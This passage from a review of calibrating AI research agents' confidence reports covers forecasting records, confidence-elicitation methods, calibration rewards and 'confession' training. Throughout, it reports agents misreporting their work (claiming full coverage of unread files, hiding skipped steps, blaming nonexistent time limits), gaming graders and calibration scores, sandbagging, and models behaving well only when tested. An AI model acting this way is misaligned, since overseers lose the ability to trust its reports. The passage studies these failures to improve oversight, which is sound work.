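The exclusions could have made these results look better than they were. Besides the ambiguous cases, Mandel and Barnes left out about 16% of forecasts because the forecasts used words such as "could" and had no number. The Brier score rose to 0.090 when they put the ambiguous forecasts back in with partial scores, and was 0.097 when they counted the forecasts without numbers as 50%, both of which are still good. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a later study of 2,013 forecasts by the same researchers, again found good calibration with some underconfidence,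 and no sign that easy topics explained the result.

They also found that replacing each stated probability with a more extreme one, such as 75% with 90%, cut the typical gap between stated and observed rates from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. However, they chose the correction using the same forecasts they used to measure the improvement. The correction also turns 90% into 100%, and the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty when a 100% forecast fails. A developer who corrects an agent's probabilities this way should test the correction on new claims.

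### Predicting which studies replicate

The closest precedent for forecasting research findings is SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It tested whether people or machines could predict which published claims in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that teams successfully replicated 49% of the 164 papers they attempted.

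Two groups forecast whether claims from 3,000 papers would replicate. One group traded on a prediction market, where prices served as probabilities, and the other held structured discussions of each claim. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares their forecasts with the results of 37 replications. Both methods had a median AUC of 0.76. The market classified a median of 73% of the claims correctly and the discussion group 68%, but with only 37 outcomes, each figure has a margin of error of about 15 points.

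The Center for Open Science's announcement gives higher figures, 78% and 76%, which come from the best-performing metric for each method. The discussion groups' dataset, *repliCATS-SCORE*, contains scores from 38 ways of combining individual judgements. Picking the best of many metrics based on 37 outcomes exaggerates accuracy, just as picking the best of 30 training variants exaggerates a drop in deception.

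The programme's automated methods did worse. *Innovations in Machine Assessment of Replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that these methods roughly matched the spread of human judgements but couldn't predict which claims would replicate.

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports better results from a public competition that began in 2025. None of the 10 teams beat a Brier score of 0.25 in the first round, but all 15 did in the second. In that round, 78% of the claims scored in the top fifth replicated, compared with 33% of those in the bottom fifth.

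For the third round, the organisers switched from SCORE's claims to claims about health behaviour, and only 8 of 15 teams beat 0.25. The automated forecasts still separated strong claims from weak ones (61% against 29%), but the claims they rated most likely to replicate did so much less often than predicted. One possible reason is that only 46% of claims replicated in this round, compared with 52% and 55% in the earlier ones. Chance may also have contributed, since the round had only 41 claims.

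### Claims that nobody can resolve

The hardest objection to all these tests is that safety assessments depend most on claims nobody can safely test, such as "this model isn't scheming". Bowkis and colleagues point out that if people can't evaluate performance on the real task, they can't directly measure whether skill on an easier task carries over to it.

SciResearch-Eval supports the objection. Each agent had to estimate the plate's properties and predict a measurement that it wasn't allowed to make. When physics was missing, the measurement always fell within the ranges given by Astra and the four newest Claude models. But the ranges that Opus, Sonnet and Haiku gave for the plate's properties contained the true values only 49% to 62% of the time. A developer who could check only the measurement would have seen no errors from any of the five models and wrongly trusted these three.

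This happens because errors in a wrong theory can cancel out in the quantities that people measure. The same could happen in alignment. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, an agent that believes the model is honest will have an excellent record of forecasting test results while being wrong about the deployed model.

Calibration can also change between sets of resolvable claims. The replication forecasts in the competition's third round kept most of their discrimination but lost calibration. Igoe and colleagues found the opposite when they trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third. The model stayed calibrated but lost discrimination. One likely explanation is that they had made half the hypotheses true in every area, whereas the competition's replication rate fell. If so, calibration carries over best when the share of true claims stays the same,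 and nobody knows that share for claims about deployed models. Even the Canadian analysts, whose overall record was good, were noticeably more underconfident on harder questions.

Testers can narrow the gap by using questions whose answers they know but the agent doesn't, as Weston and colleagues did. Testers could train some models to pursue a hidden goal, leave others alone, and ask the agent for the probability that each one has such a goal. This would test the right kind of judgement, although models deliberately trained to scheme may differ from a model that becomes a schemer by accident. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest tasks that an expert can judge but a non-expert can't, with the non-expert standing in for a human who supervises a more capable AI.

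Developers can also check claims under conditions increasingly different from the original experiment, such as a new seed, a different benchmark, a larger model and production training. In the August study of automated researchers, the winning method on one prompt injection benchmark barely worked on a second. Asking agents to forecast results like that would be far more informative than asking about another run on the first benchmark. If an agent's 90% claims hold 90% of the time for new seeds, 75% for new benchmarks and 60% for larger models, a developer has good reason not to rely on its 90% claims about deployment.

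Poor calibration on claims that people can resolve is a strong reason to distrust an agent's other probabilities, while good calibration is a much weaker reason to trust them. A developer who cites an agent's record should state the type of claim it covers. For example, the agent's 90% claims about benchmark scores might have held in 178 of 200 cases, while the agent has no record on claims about deployed models.

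## Eliciting and training accurate confidence reports

If only 76% of the claims an agent makes with 90% confidence are correct, a developer can get the probabilities from another source or train the agent to state more accurate ones. Researchers have tested both remedies mostly on short questions with a single right answer, because they can grade thousands of those in a day. They have also tested agents on longer tasks, but these involved searching the web, fixing software or reviewing files rather than running alignment experiments.

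### Where the number can come from

| Source | How it works | Extra cost on a long research task |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the agent for a probability | Almost none |
| Token probabilities | Read off how probable the model found its own words | Almost none, but many companies don't release these figures |
| Agreement | Repeat the task and see how often the answers match | The whole task again for each attempt |
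| Fresh reader | Show the evidence to a new copy of the model, or to a different model | One review |
| Track record | Look up how often similar claims have held | Little per claim, once someone has resolved enough of them |

Stated confidence works well on some agent tasks. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had agents built on five open models search the web for short, checkable answers and state their confidence after every step. Their final stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUC of about 0.85, though the confidence levels could still all have been too high. Halfway through, no measure did better than 0.60, because the agents kept changing direction, more than eight times per run on one benchmark. A developer therefore can't save much money by stopping projects that an agent doubts halfway through.

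**Token probabilities** are the probabilities a language model assigns to every possible next word or part of a word as it writes. One method, described in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the word "True". Li and colleagues tried four simpler measures based on the words the agent had written, and the best averaged about 0.70. On short questions, studies disagree about whether token probabilities beat stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the result can depend on how researchers compare the two, even for the same answers. The simpler measures suit a write-up badly because they also depend on wording. For example, the probability may be split between "reduces" and "lowers" even when the model is certain of the finding.

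**Agreement** across attempts adds information on short questions. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, report these average AUCs for three open models:

| Subject | Stated confidence, 1 attempt | Stated confidence, 8 attempts | Agreement, 8 attempts | Both combined, 2 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
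| Science and technology | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Humanities | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Two attempts that combine stated confidence with agreement between attempts beat eight attempts that use either signal alone. In the web searches, agreement among eight runs mostly did worse than a single stated confidence. Measuring agreement is also expensive for research, since eight attempts would cost about $9,000 at the roughly $1,120 that each FARS paper cost. Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time.

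Having a fresh model instance judge finished work uses fewer resources, but its judgment can be badly overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 software tasks, then showed each finished patch to a new copy of the same model and asked for the probability that the patch worked.

| Model | Average probability | Patches that worked | AUC |
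|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The readers could barely tell good patches from bad ones. Copies that saw only the task, before any work had begun, did slightly better, though the difference could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that seeing a plausible patch raises the reader's confidence. In one case the estimate was 45% before the work began, because the task depended on a setting whose exact name was hard to know. It rose to 82% after the reader saw the patch, which failed.

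The contrast with the web searches probably comes largely from the task. An agent looking for a particular person can check whether a page fits every clue, but a broken patch can look just like a working one, and a flawed alignment experiment is more like the patch.

Using another company's model doesn't fix the overconfidence. When the three models predicted whether each task would succeed, they all agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. The developer should also write the reader's instructions, because Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, found that agents that launch their own reviewers sometimes give them instructions that lead to much less critical reviews.

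Another model seems to judge whether a model's answers are correct as well as the model itself does, at least on exam questions. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict which questions Llama3-70B would get right. Llama's predictions were correct 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%.

**Track records** gave more accurate confidence estimates than introspection in the same study. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model on records of eight models' right and wrong answers. For two of those models, its probabilities were off by 2 to 3 points on average, compared with 16 for the models' stated confidence. Its AUCs were also higher (0.89 and 0.87, against 0.81 and 0.74).

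It learned from thousands of answers per model, though, and few research agents will have that many resolved claims. A developer with a short record can still use that record to correct stated probabilities. When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT's estimates to fit its results, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling can't improve how the estimates rank the patches, so the corrected figures mostly reflected how often GPT succeeds and gave little indication of which patches worked.

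### Why training can produce overclaiming

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most leading benchmarks work this way, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits doubt. Developers want high scores, so their training favours guessing. Kalai and colleagues think adding a few honesty tests won't fix this while the main benchmarks still penalise doubt.

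Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. If the test instructions state a confidence threshold t, each wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points, so a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 75%.

This argument is about short questions, but research agents can face similar incentives. The agents in the shadow evaluations, for example, had to submit a paper whatever they found. If a grader reads the write-up, the agent can also raise its score by improving the description instead of the work. Greenblatt suspects that this kind of training rewarded models for skipping the parts of a task where a failure would be obvious and not mentioning that they had skipped them. That is a guess based on the models' behaviour, since outsiders can't see the training.

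A July 2026 experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI gives more direct evidence that training can make a model more responsive to its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run, which aimed at capability and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other copy's said the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty and breaking it to finish a coding task.

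| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended more on the grader than the early version's did. It wasn't simply less honest, since it kept its promise more often than the early version when it thought the grader valued honesty. The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests about style, such as which quotation marks to use, though its strength varied by test.

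Højmark and colleagues didn't ask for confidence reports and tested versions other than the released model. But a research agent with this tendency could grade its claims carefully when it expected an audit and overstate them when it expected the grader to prefer exciting results. An agent's record in announced audits may therefore be better than its record on ordinary work.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

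A developer can make the reward depend on the stated confidence as well as the answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

y − (q − y)²

If an answer has probability p of being right, the model does best by stating q = p. Its expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the model still gains by finding the answer most likely to be right.

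Damani and colleagues tested this on short questions with a small model (7 billion parameters). On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1% compared with 63.0%). On mathematics, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

The improvement only partly carried over to other subjects. On six sets of questions unlike the first training set, the error averaged 0.40 before training, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after training with the new reward. An error of 0.21 is still large, and alignment experiments differ from the training questions much more than those six sets did.

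The size of the penalty matters too. If the developer doubles it, the expected reward becomes p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. The model can then do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with confidence close to zero, which scores about zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, saw this happen in a small model:

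| Reward | Easy questions right | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| With the Brier penalty | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| With double the penalty | 53% | 23% | 10% |

The model gave up mostly on the harder questions. The doubled penalty reduced its accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but did not lower it on another set.

Even with a sound reward, a model may state only a narrow range of confidence values. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that on coding problems, models trained for calibration mostly stated a few values, and gave the same ones to right and wrong answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points to a possible cause. This type of training learns only from the values a model states, so a model that always states 90% or 95% never learns that 40% would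 sometimes earn a higher reward.

None of these studies trained an agent on the outcomes of its own research claims. Doing so would require determining the outcome of every claim, which would be easy for benchmark scores, slow for replications and perhaps impossible for claims about scheming.

### Separate reports of shortcuts

Another approach is to have the model report problems with its work in a separate document. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's version. After finishing a task, the model lists what a good answer should have achieved, says whether its own answer did so, and notes any doubts. Training rewards this "confession" only for honesty. A model that cheated keeps whatever reward the cheating earned, even if it admits to cheating.

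The confession's judge is also a model that can be fooled, but Barak and colleagues expect honesty to be the easier way to earn the reward. If an honest solution to a hard coding task has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance, the trick will earn the task's reward more often. Lying about the trick in the confession might also work 50% of the time, but admitting it should work more often because an admission is easy to make and verify.

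One experiment tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to print "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge got worse at noticing failures as training went on. The same judge graded the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

In later tests on other kinds of bad behaviour, training made the model much more likely to admit that the behaviour had caused it to fail an objective. Results varied and seemed to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance. In most of those cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it was trying to avoid a high score.

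A research agent's confession could cover how many times it ran each model, which runs the write-up leaves out, and which parts of the task it skipped. Asking Fable 5 directly might have exposed the reruns it barely mentioned in its write-up.

Confessions are less likely to reveal honest mistakes. Barak and colleagues found that models were more likely to miss a failure when they were confused than when they had misbehaved on purpose. For example, an agent that believes a flawed benchmark is sound will not report the flaw. They also warn that a model may answer truthfully only the questions that someone thought to ask.

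Training a model to confess could change how it does its main work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporting in a small add-on that is switched off while the model works.

### Prompts and templates

Changing the prompt can reduce a model's overconfidence without training. Kaddour and colleagues asked some fresh model instances to look for bugs in a patch before giving a probability that it was correct. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, while the cost rose from $0.23 to $0.52 per patch. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad patches, so the prompt lowered its confidence without making it better at telling them apart. Claude and Gemini lowered their estimates more for bad patches, as a developer would want, but with only 100 tasks that difference could be due to chance.

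Agents often fail to disclose gaps in their work even when asked how they did it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models sets of files to review and asked them to say how they had scoped the review. All the files fit within the models' memory. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though seeing a single distinctive line counted as reading it. In 80% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed full coverage or didn't disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

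Nobody seems to have tested a template that requires a reason for every confidence grade. The closest evidence suggests that a detailed checklist works better when a separate reader uses it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found false or unsupported claims in 37% of 435 reports from real software projects. They turned the common types into a checklist for an AI detector, with items such as whether a test covered the version the agent delivered. The detector scored 93 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed problems and false alarms, while GPT-6 Astra scored about 80 when simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

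### How an agent could game the standard

An agent can avoid being accused of overclaiming by hedging everything. But if 90% of its claims hold and it gives each one 60% confidence, its Brier score is 0.18, twice the 0.09 it would have got by saying 90%. Graders can detect this hedging by checking how often claims at each grade hold. If nine in ten of an agent's "low certainty" claims replicate, the grade is too low to be useful.

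Developers can cause this problem themselves. Tan and colleagues tested rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, which may appeal to anyone worried about overclaims. One of these rewards cut accuracy on easy problems in a math dataset from 53% to 33%, though it did little harm elsewhere.

An agent can improve its scores by splitting off easy claims. Suppose it makes ten important claims at 90% and only six hold. Its Brier score is 0.33, worse than if it had said 50% every time. If it adds 40 trivial claims at 99%, such as "the trained model produced an answer to every question", and all of them hold, its average falls to 0.066, which is better than the Canadian intelligence analysts' 0.074. Its AUC is now 0.93, even though it can't tell which of its important claims will hold.

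To keep an agent from raising its score with trivial claims, the developer should choose which claims to score before the experiment starts, and score each project's main claims separately. The developer could also have a cheap model forecast the same claims from their wording alone, and give the agent credit only for forecasting more accurately than that model does. Trivial claims would then earn almost nothing, because the model can predict that they will hold without seeing the experiment.

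An agent can complete all six parts of a confidence statement and still open its abstract with the original overclaim. It can also use the limitations entry to excuse missing work. Greenblatt found that when an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, agents often called it future work or a documented limitation, or blamed time limits that didn't exist.

A developer can test whether the form responds to the evidence by comparing two copies of the agent, as Højmark and colleagues do. Both copies write up the same result, but the first copy's logs show a single variant, while the second's show that the result was the best of 30. The second copy should report a lower likelihood and certainty, and its abstract should make a weaker claim. If only the limitations entry changes, the agent has learned only to fill in the form. The developer should make the test look like ordinary work.
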